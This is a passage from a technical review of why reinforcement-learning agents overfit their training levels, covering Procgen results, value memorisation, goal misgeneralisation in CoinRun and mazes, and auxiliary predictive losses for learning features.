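All four narrowed the gap or raised the score on new levels. Combining the L2 penalty, batch normalisation and augmentation worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, which suggests that they address similar problems.

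Adding randomness during training worked better than all the other remedies, whether the researchers replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave it a bigger bonus for keeping its policy random. These runs lasted 512 million steps, twice as long as the runs with the L2 penalty, so the comparison isn't quite even. Randomness may help by pushing the agent off a memorised route into situations it would otherwise never meet. But in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, random starting positions and sticky actions during training improved test scores only a little.

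*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition in which tuning raised scores considerably. Each agent could train on 200 levels of a game for 8 million steps. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score, the winning team averaged 0.61 on randomly drawn levels, while the organisers' PPO baseline averaged 0.20. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the same team scored 0.77 and the baseline 0.37. The baseline therefore scored low partly because it overfitted and partly because it learned too slowly to do well in 8 million steps.

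The competitors disagreed about augmentation. The winners found that randomly shifting the images helped most consistently. The runners-up found no benefit from augmentation, dropout or batch normalisation, and reached 0.53 with plain PPO, an L2 penalty and careful tuning. One possible reason for such disagreements is the choice of augmentation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that an agent's ability to handle new visual conditions depends heavily on which augmentation it trained with, and they got better results by mixing two.

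### How large is the gap now?

In recent Procgen results, agents still score lower on new levels than on their training levels, though the gap has narrowed. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game at the easy setting. Their best agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels and 0.674 on new ones. With the standard IMPALA encoder, the best score on new levels was 0.527.

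Part of the improvement came from sharper images. Procgen normally shows the agent images of 64 by 64 pixels, which can make it hard to tell which way a small fish or aircraft is facing. Trumpp and colleagues raised the resolution to as much as 112 by 112. The IMPALA encoder makes poor use of the extra detail because it flattens its final grid of features into one vector, and the next layer needs separate weights for every position in the grid. In the widest network, that layer has about 2.1 million weights at the normal resolution and 6.4 million at the highest.

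The better encoder, called Impoola, first averages each feature over the whole image, so the next layer needs only about 33,000 weights at any resolution. Impoola's gap shrank from about 0.3 to 0.23 as the resolution rose from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects. These agents trained on the same reward as before, so some of the gap in earlier results came from blurred images and an unsuitable layer.

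An average over 16 games can hide complete failures. In Heist, the agent must collect coloured keys to open the locks between it and a gem. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps. They scored 6.94 on the training levels, compared with 3.54 for random actions. On new levels, their score stayed close to that of random actions, so nearly everything they had learned was specific to the training levels.

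Scores can also depend on how the researcher turns the policy into actions. In Miner, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 on new levels when they drew each action at random from the policy's probabilities. When the same agents always took the most probable action, they averaged 0.60, less than the 1.17 for random actions. Keshari checked the published code of 11 earlier projects that tested agents on new levels, and in nine of them the evaluation code did not explicitly specify which of the two rules to use.

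An agent that scores low on both training levels and new ones may have stopped improving during training, which is a different problem from failing to generalize. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) traces some plateaus in training to updates based on too few samples. With more than a million copies of the environment running at once, performance in a complex, open-ended domain kept improving for up to a trillion steps.

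Robots can overfit in the same way. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained drones to race through gates. Policies trained on a single track completed none of the unseen tracks. A policy trained on a changing set of generated tracks completed 69.8% of them, and a version that steered by camera images completed 60.8%. The best earlier method completed 2.4%.

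The policies trained on a single track seem to have memorised one flight path. When Green and colleagues added a gate directly on a drone's usual path, it passed through the gate and then crashed. Another drone turned right on an unfamiliar track because its training track had started with a right turn, although the gates now led the other way. Training rewarded the drones at every step for getting closer to the next gate, so infrequent reward cannot explain these failures.

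The policy trained on many tracks also completed all four of the human-designed tracks on which the researchers flew a real drone. In simulation, it was about 15% slower on those tracks than policies trained for each one. When the researchers generated training tracks by placing gates at random instead of along a smooth curve, a combined measure of success and speed on unseen tracks fell by half.

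### Is the reward to blame?

Most of these experiments vary the number of levels, the network or the regularisation, and keep the reward the same. They show that reward-trained agents overfit, but supervised networks also overfit small datasets. To find out whether reward makes the problem worse, researchers have to change the training signal while keeping the levels the same.

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested behaviour cloning, which trains networks to imitate recorded play without using reward, on the Procgen games. The networks learned from a million steps of expert play on 200 levels of each game. They did worse on new levels than on the training levels, and worse on new levels than PPO agents that had learned from reward by playing. Recordings from more levels improved their scores on new levels considerably, but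 more recordings from the same levels did not.

So a network trained without any reward can still do worse on new levels than on the ones it trained on. PPO's better score may come from its agents' experience rather than from reward, because they gathered that experience themselves and practised recovering from their own mistakes, which an expert's recordings seldom include.

For a fairer comparison, Mediratta and colleagues also used the same recordings to train agents with three offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn value functions from the recorded rewards. On a mixture of expert and weaker play, behaviour cloning scored higher on new levels than any of the three, but the average drop from training levels to new ones was similar for all the methods. This is only weak evidence that learning from reward does not make the drop larger, because an agent that scores poorly on its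 training levels has less room to drop. The three methods also rely on bootstrapping, so their low scores may not be due to reward itself.

The behaviour that a network learns can matter more than whether it learns from reward. For *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing 200 levels of two Procgen games, Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level, while others saw only the area around their character and had to explore. The researchers then trained networks to copy each group, always giving the networks the full image. Both kinds of network came close to the maximum score on the training levels. As training went on, the networks that copied the exploring players kept improving on new levels, while the others' scores declined slightly.

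The exploring players took more steps, so their recordings contained more data. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers trained another network on more than twice as many recordings of players who saw the whole maze, enough to match the total number of steps, but it still overfitted. The effect was even larger on a real robot arm that learned to insert pegs from demonstrations with two shapes. The arm succeeded with two new shapes in 20% and 17% of attempts after ordinary demonstrations, and in 100% and 96% when the demonstrators could not see the shape of the hole.

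Zisselman and colleagues support this with a bound on how far a cloned policy falls short of the best policy for each level. One term in the bound grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}},$$

where $I$ is the amount of information about the particular level that the demonstrator uses, and $m$ is the number of levels in the recordings. As far as this term is concerned, halving the information is worth as much as doubling the number of levels.

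None of these networks learned from reward, but the result suggests one way reward could contribute to the gap. Discounting favours the shortest route through a maze, and the first turn on that route may depend on walls at the far end. A slower strategy, such as following one wall, uses only nearby information and works in many mazes. Zisselman and colleagues note that some exploratory behaviours also generalised better than reward-maximising behaviour in their earlier work on reinforcement learning.

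## What do the features pick up instead of what was intended?

An agent that does well on its training levels but badly on new ones usually relies on a cue that was reliable only during training. One such cue is which level the agent is in, and learning to estimate value can lead its encoder to represent this.

### Same screen, different value

In Ninja, one of the Procgen games, the goal is always to the right and the agent sees only part of the level at a time. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels that open with the same arrangement of bombs and platform, one on a black background and one on a blue background. The best first move is the same in both. But a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. Reaching the goal earns 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999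 the two opening screens have the values

$$10\times 0.999^{24}\approx 9.76,\qquad 10\times 0.999^{50}\approx 9.51.$$

If the encoder gives both screens the same features, the best single estimate is 9.64, which is off by about 0.13 for each screen. To remove that error, the features must differ between the two levels, and the background colour is an easy way to distinguish them. The policy does not need this distinction, and in a new level a black background does not indicate how far away the goal is.

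The difference is small here because the agent finishes both levels. Values depend on the current policy, so they can differ by nearly the full 10 while an agent still fails in some levels and succeeds in others. Training then pushes the network much harder to identify levels.

If the actor and critic share an encoder, the policy can come to depend on these level-specific features too. Raileanu and Fergus found signs of them in a PPO agent trained on 200 levels. During one Ninja level, its value estimate rose almost in a straight line, as though it tracked the number of steps remaining, which the screen doesn't show. The value estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't rise this way. Agents trained on more levels also had larger value errors and better scores on new levels. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since training on more levels makes values harder to memorise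 and also improves generalisation for other reasons.

Their intervention is more convincing. They gave the critic its own network and trained the policy network to predict the advantage of each action instead of the value of each state. In the Ninja example, a wasted step reduces the expected return by about 0.01 in either level, so the levels differ a thousand times less in that advantage than in value. The resulting agent, DAAC, averaged 162 on new Procgen levels, on a scale where PPO scores 100. A variant called IDAAC also trained the encoder so that its features would not reveal which of two screens came first in an episode, but this raised the average only to 164.

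DAAC's scores on its training levels rose as well, to 131, so part of the improvement came from better learning in general. The benefit varied by game. In Maze, DAAC scored the same as PPO on new levels (5.5) but much lower on training levels (6.6 against 9.1), so it memorised less without learning anything more useful. But in tests on four games, agents did worse when value gradients reached the policy network, even if that network also predicted advantages. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage works better. The advantage, like the value, is calculated entirely from reward, so DAAC improved its features without any new source of information.

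### Separating the actor from the critic

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured directly how much the features reveal about the level. They used mutual information,

$$I(Z;L)=H(L)-H(L\mid Z),$$

which is the amount by which knowing the features $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the level $L$. With 200 equally likely levels it can be at most 7.6 bits. The table shows how the features of PPO agents on Procgen changed when the actor and critic had separate encoders instead of a shared one.

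| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are successive | −96% | +324% |

The first row fits the value memorisation account. When the actor was separated from the critic, its features carried less information about the level, and the critic's features carried more.

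In the second row, the actor's features surprisingly contained more information about value even though they no longer received value gradients. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the agent's experience. The critic's estimates help determine which actions the policy learns to prefer, and with a separate critic the agent visited states whose images contained more information about value. The proportion of this information that the actor's encoder retained did not change significantly. So a change in the features doesn't always mean that the encoder has learned to extract something different.

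Garcin and colleagues also prove that the generalisation gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ stands for the actor's features, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is a constant set by the range of possible values. Reducing the level information by 20% lowers this limit by 11%. The actual gap may be far below the limit, so it need not shrink by the same amount.

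The actor and critic need different features, as in the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor's ideal encoder has only two outputs, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The critic has to know how many parts are left, which depends on the level. Its ideal features don't show whether the current part is defective, so no policy could act well on them alone.

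In this example, the actor's ideal encoder keeps only the best action, which is the coarsest of the three levels of abstraction. It would generalise well to new assembly lines but be nearly useless if the designers changed which defects mattered.

Raileanu and Fergus warned that simply separating the two networks would not work, because earlier research had found the policy's gradients too noisy to train an encoder on their own. But Garcin and colleagues found that separated PPO agents did better on both training and new levels, and outperformed even a shared network with four times as many parameters. It is unclear why the findings disagree, though differences in tuning could explain it.

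Value gradients can sometimes help. Phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO, periodically trains the policy network to predict values from a much larger collection of experience than PPO uses for an update. It scored 152 on new levels in Raileanu and Fergus's comparison. Garcin and colleagues found that this extra value training improved performance only when the collection was large and varied. They suggest that varied experience favours features that predict value across levels, such as the distance to a visible enemy, over features that identify a single level.

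### Clocks and clouds

Irrelevant details can also become cues for reasons unrelated to the critic. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward is progress to the right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

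The scoreboard changes as the character advances, and the game is predictable enough that the time on the clock indicates roughly where a practised agent is and what it should do next. When Song and colleagues showed an agent only the scoreboard, it reached the same training reward of 5,000 as an agent that saw the whole screen. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one. The agents earned reward throughout each level, so this failure can occur even when reward is frequent.

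To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues write the observation as

$$o=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $f(s)$ is the part of the picture that means the same thing in every level, $g_\theta(s)$ is the part that depends on the level $\theta$, and $h$ combines them, while the underlying task stays the same across levels.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the correct action is a number $s$. The agent observes $s$ and a decoration $d$, which equals $s$ in the first level and $-s$ in the second. Its policy is

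$$a=w_1s+w_2d.$$

In the first level, any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect play. If both start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at $w_1=w_2=0.5$. With these weights, the two terms cancel in the second level and the agent does nothing. Training on both levels would leave only one perfect solution, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$.

Song and colleagues studied a larger version, a linear control problem with 100 useful inputs and 1,000 that depended on the level. More irrelevant inputs widened the gap between training and test performance. Extra linear layers narrowed it, even though they don't let a network represent any new policies. For a one-step version of the task, they proved that gradient descent from random initial weights must leave a gap.

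These linear agents learned from the exact gradient of the objective rather than estimates from sampled rewards, so noisy or infrequent reward cannot be the cause here. Even perfect information about the objective does not determine whether an agent uses $s$ or $d$ if both work equally well in training.

### The coin that moved

The same ambiguity can affect which goal an agent appears to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, as in the original game. When the researchers placed it elsewhere in new levels, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

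This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Agents trained on too few levels fail differently, and often can't get through a new level at all. The agents here trained on plenty of levels, but none of those levels separated the coin from the end wall. If a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are equal in every training episode, they produce the same returns, TD targets and gradients, so training is identical whichever one the designers intended.

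Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had not learned to value the coin either.

The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases. Both used the same convolutional encoder, so one set of features supported two different cues.

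Such an agent often runs into the coin by accident while heading right, so how often it collects the coin is a poor measure of what it has learned. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese placed somewhere in a region around the top right corner, and the agents kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

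It is not obvious that 2% should be enough. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 45% of the levels where its position is random, roughly as the baseline agent did. If such levels make up 2% of training, ignoring the coin costs the agent only

$$0.02\times 0.45=0.009,$$

or 0.9% of its average return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this point as a theorem. When levels that separate the two goals are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong one can still come close to the highest possible expected return. The paper proposes minimising the regret in the worst case instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. A rare type of level then counts as much as a common one, and the paper proves that policies close to the optimum for this objective are robust to goal misgeneralisation.

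The substitute goal doesn't have to match the real one perfectly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. The researchers suggest that the agents learned to value keys partly because keys were more frequent than the reward.

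Supervised networks take shortcuts too. As Langosco and colleagues note, many different patterns can explain a training set equally well, and a network may learn one that fails on other data. A network trained to copy an expert's moves in the original CoinRun levels would face the same ambiguity as one trained with PPO, because the expert would always run to the right. Reward may be more ambiguous than some other signals, since a score of 10 doesn't identify the object that earned it. But a more detailed signal would help only if it distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

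### Which cue wins?

When several cues predict the reward equally well, which ones a network learns to use depends on the network and its training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with PPO agents in small mazes. Each training maze contained an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and reaching it ended the episode with a reward of 1. Every other step gave a reward of −0.1. An agent trained only with red crosses could succeed by looking for red things, for crosses or for both.

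The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on a single object, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these twelve, trained further on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including some with unfamiliar colours and shapes. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first.

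Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}},$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. That figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects present.

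Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred other crosses. Colour sometimes mattered more, and an agent trained on a red diamond preferred other red objects. The cross had the strongest effect of all the features and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Such exceptions may help explain an apparently contradictory result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour, in 89% of 102 trials. Whether a network follows shape or colour seems to depend on how easily it can pick out the particular shapes and colours involved.

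Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross continued to favour blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and largely prevented it from learning the new one. For instance, an agent that had already learned to reach another red object gained much less of a preference for crosses from training on red crosses than an untrained agent did.

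Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. In a simplified version of it, an object's score is the sum of one weight for its colour and one for its shape, and training raises both weights equally until the goal's score reaches 1. The table shows the results when all weights start at zero.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
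| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a score of 0.5, so the second stage only needs to raise the score by another 0.5. Half of that increase goes to the weight for red and half to the weight for crosses, so the cross weight ends up at 0.25 instead of 0.5. The agent also keeps its preference for diamonds, because nothing in the second stage lowers their weight.

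The full model lets some features gain weight faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the weights of others. It predicted the agents' choices much better than a version that considered only the last goal, with an average divergence between predicted and observed choices of 0.151, compared with 0.204. A version that used both goals but ignored their order did almost as well, at 0.153. So an agent's earlier training clearly matters, but the order of the stages explains relatively little of the overall variation.

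The researchers note that their findings are also consistent with loss of plasticity and with gradient starvation. In gradient starvation, the features a network learns quickly reduce the error so much that little gradient is left for learning the others. The researchers used one network design, one algorithm and one run for each training sequence, so the ranking of shapes and colours may not hold in other setups.

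### Missing or unused?

When an agent runs past a coin, its encoder may not represent the coin, or its policy head may not use the features that represent it. Training a new head on a few levels with moved coins can help only if the encoder represents the coin.

Behaviour alone can show that a feature is present, but not that it is missing. Brown and Young's agents favoured blue objects after training on red crosses, so their features must still have distinguished blue from other colours. But an agent that is indifferent to colour may still have features that represent it. Likewise, in the moved-coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues measured the outputs of the actor and critic, which don't show whether a different head could have located the coin. A probe trained on images with the coin in many places could help answer that.

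Garcin and colleagues' measurements show that the features contain information about the level, but not that the policy uses it. Song and colleagues trained new agents with a black rectangle covering the scoreboard. Their result shows that the visible scoreboard affected what the agents learned, but because the agents were new, it doesn't show what the original agents' features had left out.

The clearest evidence comes from examining and altering a network's internal activity. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies an agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the area where the cheese had been during training. The researchers analysed its choices in about 5,000 mazes, at the squares where the routes to the two places diverge. They found features that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could redirect the agent in predictable ways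 by changing the network's activity. The network therefore represented the cheese and could use that information but did not always do so, which means that, at least in this agent, goal misgeneralisation did not result from a missing feature.

Another approach is to give the network ready-made features. Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (*Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, 2023) trained agents on Procgen with three kinds of input: ordinary images, images that separated objects from the background, and images that labelled every element. If labels greatly improve an agent's score on new levels, then learning to see was a large part of what made the game difficult. By this test, CoinRun is one of the games that are hard to see, while Heist and Miner are relatively easy.

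This test used the ordinary games, with the coin in its usual place. Labelled images would let an agent recognise the coin from the start, but they wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the reward. In training levels where the coin is always at the end, an agent with perfect vision could still learn to run to the right.

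## What changes when the features get a second training signal?

If reward carries too little information to build good features, a second training signal should improve the features even when it carries no information about reward. Researchers usually add such signals to raise scores, but their experiments also test this explanation.

### What an added loss can show

The usual method attaches an extra head to the encoder and trains it on an auxiliary task, a prediction or control problem that exists only to shape the features. The encoder then learns from

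$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the extra task affects the encoder. Once training ends, the extra head has no further use.

Before the maze agent first reaches the exit, $L_{\text{RL}}$ gives its encoder no useful direction, but a head that predicts the next image provides a training signal at every step. An extra head can also keep features from becoming too narrow. In the two-key example, both keys were worth 1, so an encoder could give them the same features without increasing the reward loss. If an extra head must output the key's colour, coded as 1 for red and −1 for blue, then its best output for identical features is 0, with a squared error of 1 for either key. Separating the keys removes that error and leaves the reward loss at zero, so it lowers the total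 loss for any positive $\lambda$.

A better score doesn't prove the reward was too poor a signal, though. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020) point out in *Work in Progress* that denser gradients might lead a network to the same features faster, or to different and better ones. An extra loss may also keep the features from collapsing, as predicting random rewards did, or change how the agent explores.

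A second training signal may even make up for a fault in the training set-up. In Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal's experiments with the 3D game VizDoom, an actor-critic agent learned well from stretches of 128 steps but failed with stretches of 8, which make it rely more on bootstrapping. Adding a head that predicted the screen brought performance back to its original level and sometimes above it, but restoring the original batch size without that head did not. The game and its reward were the same throughout, so a lack of information in the reward can't have caused the failure.

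### UNREAL

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added three tasks to A3C, an actor-critic agent with a convolutional encoder and a recurrent memory. They called the result UNREAL and trained it on the combined loss

$$L_{\text{UNREAL}} = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}}.$$

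The sum over $c$ is the pixel control term. It divides the central 80 by 80 pixels of the screen into 400 cells, and for each cell a Q-learning head estimates how much each action would eventually change the pixels there. With the 17 actions in the 3D tasks, the head makes 6,800 estimates at every step. The agent never uses these estimates to choose actions. They are meant to make the encoder represent whatever the agent can influence, on the assumption that large changes in the picture often mark important events.

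$L_{\text{RP}}$ is the reward prediction loss. The encoder processes three successive frames, and a head predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The examples come from the last 2,000 steps of play, rebalanced so that half of them precede a reward. If a reward follows only 1% of frames, learning whether one follows gives an average of 0.08 bits of information per example, and rebalancing raises this to 1 bit. The agent gets no extra rewards but trains on them far more often. Such a skewed sample would distort a value estimate, but nothing else in the agent uses these predictions, so the skew does no harm here. $L_{\text{VR}}$ trains the critic again on recent stretches of play.

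Only pixel control adds a training signal unrelated to reward, so an agent with just the other two tasks would still count as trained on reward alone.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D platform with mazes, fruit gathering and laser tag. They tried 50 random settings of the learning rate and exploration bonus for each level and averaged the best three. UNREAL's mean score was 87% of an expert human's, compared with 54% for A3C, and its median was 92%, compared with 45%. The paper says the mean more than doubled, but only the median did. On average, UNREAL needed about a tenth as many steps to reach A3C's best score. A3C learned nothing in one fruit-gathering level.

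Each of the three tasks improved the agent by itself, and combinations improved it more. The gain from pixel control supports the view that features need a training signal besides reward. The gain from rebalanced reward prediction shows a different problem, which is that A3C had not learned all it could from the rewards it already had.

### An encoder without a reward gradient

Stooke and colleagues went further and blocked the reward gradient from the encoder. Their encoder learns from augmented temporal contrast (ATC), a task in which the network must pick out the screen that came $k$ steps after a given screen from a batch of several hundred. They set $k$ to 1 for simulated robots and 3 for Atari games.

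Before the comparison, ATC shifts the screens at random by up to four pixels. The encoder and a linear layer compress the earlier screen $i$ into a short code, and a small network turns this into a prediction $p_i$ of the later screen's code. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the actual codes $\bar c_j$ of the later screens. Each pairing gets a score $l_{ij} = p_i W \bar c_j$, where $W$ is a learned matrix, and the loss is

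$$L_{\text{ATC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\log \frac{\exp l_{ii}}{\sum_j \exp l_{ij}}\right].$$

The loss is low when the true match scores well above the others. With 512 screens in a batch, the identity of the match can carry up to 9 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for the success or failure of a whole episode. Many of the 9 bits may be irrelevant to the task, but they are available from the start, without any reward.

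In a laser-tag level from DeepMind Lab (formerly Labyrinth), opponents appear often but an untrained agent rarely tags one. Agents trained end to end stayed at an average score of zero. Agents whose encoders learned only from ATC made progress, and with twice as many ATC updates they matched agents whose encoders received both signals. All the agents had the same reward and policy learning rule, so poor features must have partly held the reward-only agents back. However, the agents didn't all learn from the same experience. They all had to get their first tags by luck, but those with better features could learn from them sooner and so get more tags.

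Reward can also influence an encoder by affecting which images it learns from. In one maze level, the goal object is rarely in view, and the detached encoder at first did slightly worse than end-to-end training. Stooke and colleagues then sampled screens more often if large rewards had followed them, and the detached encoder outperformed end-to-end training, although its gradients still came only from ATC.

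The method also addressed the second drawback, that features may suit only one task. Stooke and colleagues trained a single encoder for only 20,000 updates on recordings from four simulated robot tasks. They then froze it and used it in new agents for four other tasks, three of which involved a body that wasn't in the recordings. These agents did as well as or better than agents trained end to end, especially where reward was sparse. So features learned without reward can serve several rewards. But the study compared these agents with ones trained end to end on each new task, not with ones that used a frozen encoder trained on a different reward.

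Atari games were harder for the detached encoder, which matched end-to-end training in five of eight games but did worse in the other three, most clearly in Breakout and Space Invaders. Adding ATC to the reward loss, or using it only to set the encoder's initial weights, improved results in these games. For Space Invaders, it was enough to pre-train the encoder on 100,000 steps of random play and then switch to reward gradients. The reward evidently provided information about these games that the encoder did not get from ATC.

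In Breakout, this may have been the importance of the ball. Stooke and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen produced the strongest activity in several encoders. An encoder from a weaker version of ATC concentrated on the paddle, which is enough to tell most screens apart. The full version compares screens from neighbouring moments, when the paddle has hardly moved. Its encoder concentrated near the ball, as the reward-trained one did. An ATC encoder trained on recordings of skilled play and then frozen matched end-to-end training in Breakout. So the loss can produce adequate features for the game, and the trouble during live training may have come from the agent's own early experience or from features that kept changing while the policy was learning to use them.

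In these maps, reward-trained encoders sometimes responded to the score display as well as the main objects, a weakness they shared with the Sonic agents that relied on the scoreboard. ATC encoders responded only to the main objects in those scenes.

Features transferred less well between Atari games than between robot tasks. When an agent played one game using an encoder trained on seven others, performance dropped in most games, but the results were still much better than with a frozen random encoder.

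### How reward and prediction complement each other

Many newer agents predict the features of the next observation instead of its pixels. If the encoder is trained on this task alone, it can learn to give every image the same features, which makes the next features perfectly predictable but useless.

*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) demonstrates this in a small counting environment. (A JEPA is a network that predicts its own features.) Each image contains zero to eight objects at random positions. The two actions are adding and removing an object, and the reward is 1 when the count equals a fixed target and 0 otherwise. A network trained only to predict reward separated the counts coarsely. One trained only to predict its next features collapsed, placing all the images in a single cluster. A network trained to predict both formed nine clusters, one for each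 count.

This happens because predicting the next features forces the encoder to separate counts that reward alone does not. If the target is four, predicting reward forces the encoder to separate four from every other count. Adding an object to three or removing one from five gives four, so the network can predict its next features only if it also separates three and five from the rest and from each other. Two and six must then differ from the remaining counts, and the same reasoning extends outwards until all nine counts are distinct. The result is the finest of the three grades of state abstraction, which preserves both the reward and the dynamics.

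The example shows why a sparse reward can be more useful with a second training signal than alone, even if that signal isn't good enough by itself. But the network learned from recordings of a random policy, which could reach the target count in a few steps. If the recordings had contained no reward, the combined loss would have had the same useless solution as prediction alone.

### Larger networks and predictive losses

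In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained PPO at four network sizes to control two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Plain PPO, which trains on reward alone, gained little or nothing from a larger network. On HalfCheetah some larger networks did worse than smaller ones, and on Humanoid performance stayed nearly flat. Adding predictive losses improved performance at every size. Both tasks give reward throughout an episode, so the benefit of prediction isn't limited to tasks where reward is rare.

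The main experiments use MR.Q, which adds an encoder and predictive losses to TD3, an actor-critic method that learns values by bootstrapping. Extra heads use the current features and action to predict the next features, the reward and whether the episode is about to end. Because the reward is one of these targets, the second signal is not entirely new. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q with Newt, an agent that learns a world model and plans by simulating action sequences inside it. A single network learned many tasks at once, with a short text embedding to identify each one. After 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks.

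Newt also trains its features on predictive losses, so that comparison mainly tests whether an agent needs planning as well, rather than whether predictive losses help. A third agent is more relevant: TD3 without an encoder, which took the raw state and the text embedding directly as input.

| Agent | Predictive losses | Planning | Compared with Newt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newt | yes | yes | – |
| MR.Q | yes | no | matched or better in all 10 groups |
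| TD3 without encoder | no | no | matched or better in all 4 groups tested |

So predictive losses were not necessary to match the world-model agent. MR.Q beat the encoder-free agent in three of the four groups and tied in the other, which suggests that its losses did help. But MR.Q also has an encoder, which the other agent lacks, and that may account for part of the improvement. In most of these experiments the input was a list of quantities such as positions and speeds, which needs much less encoding than an image does.

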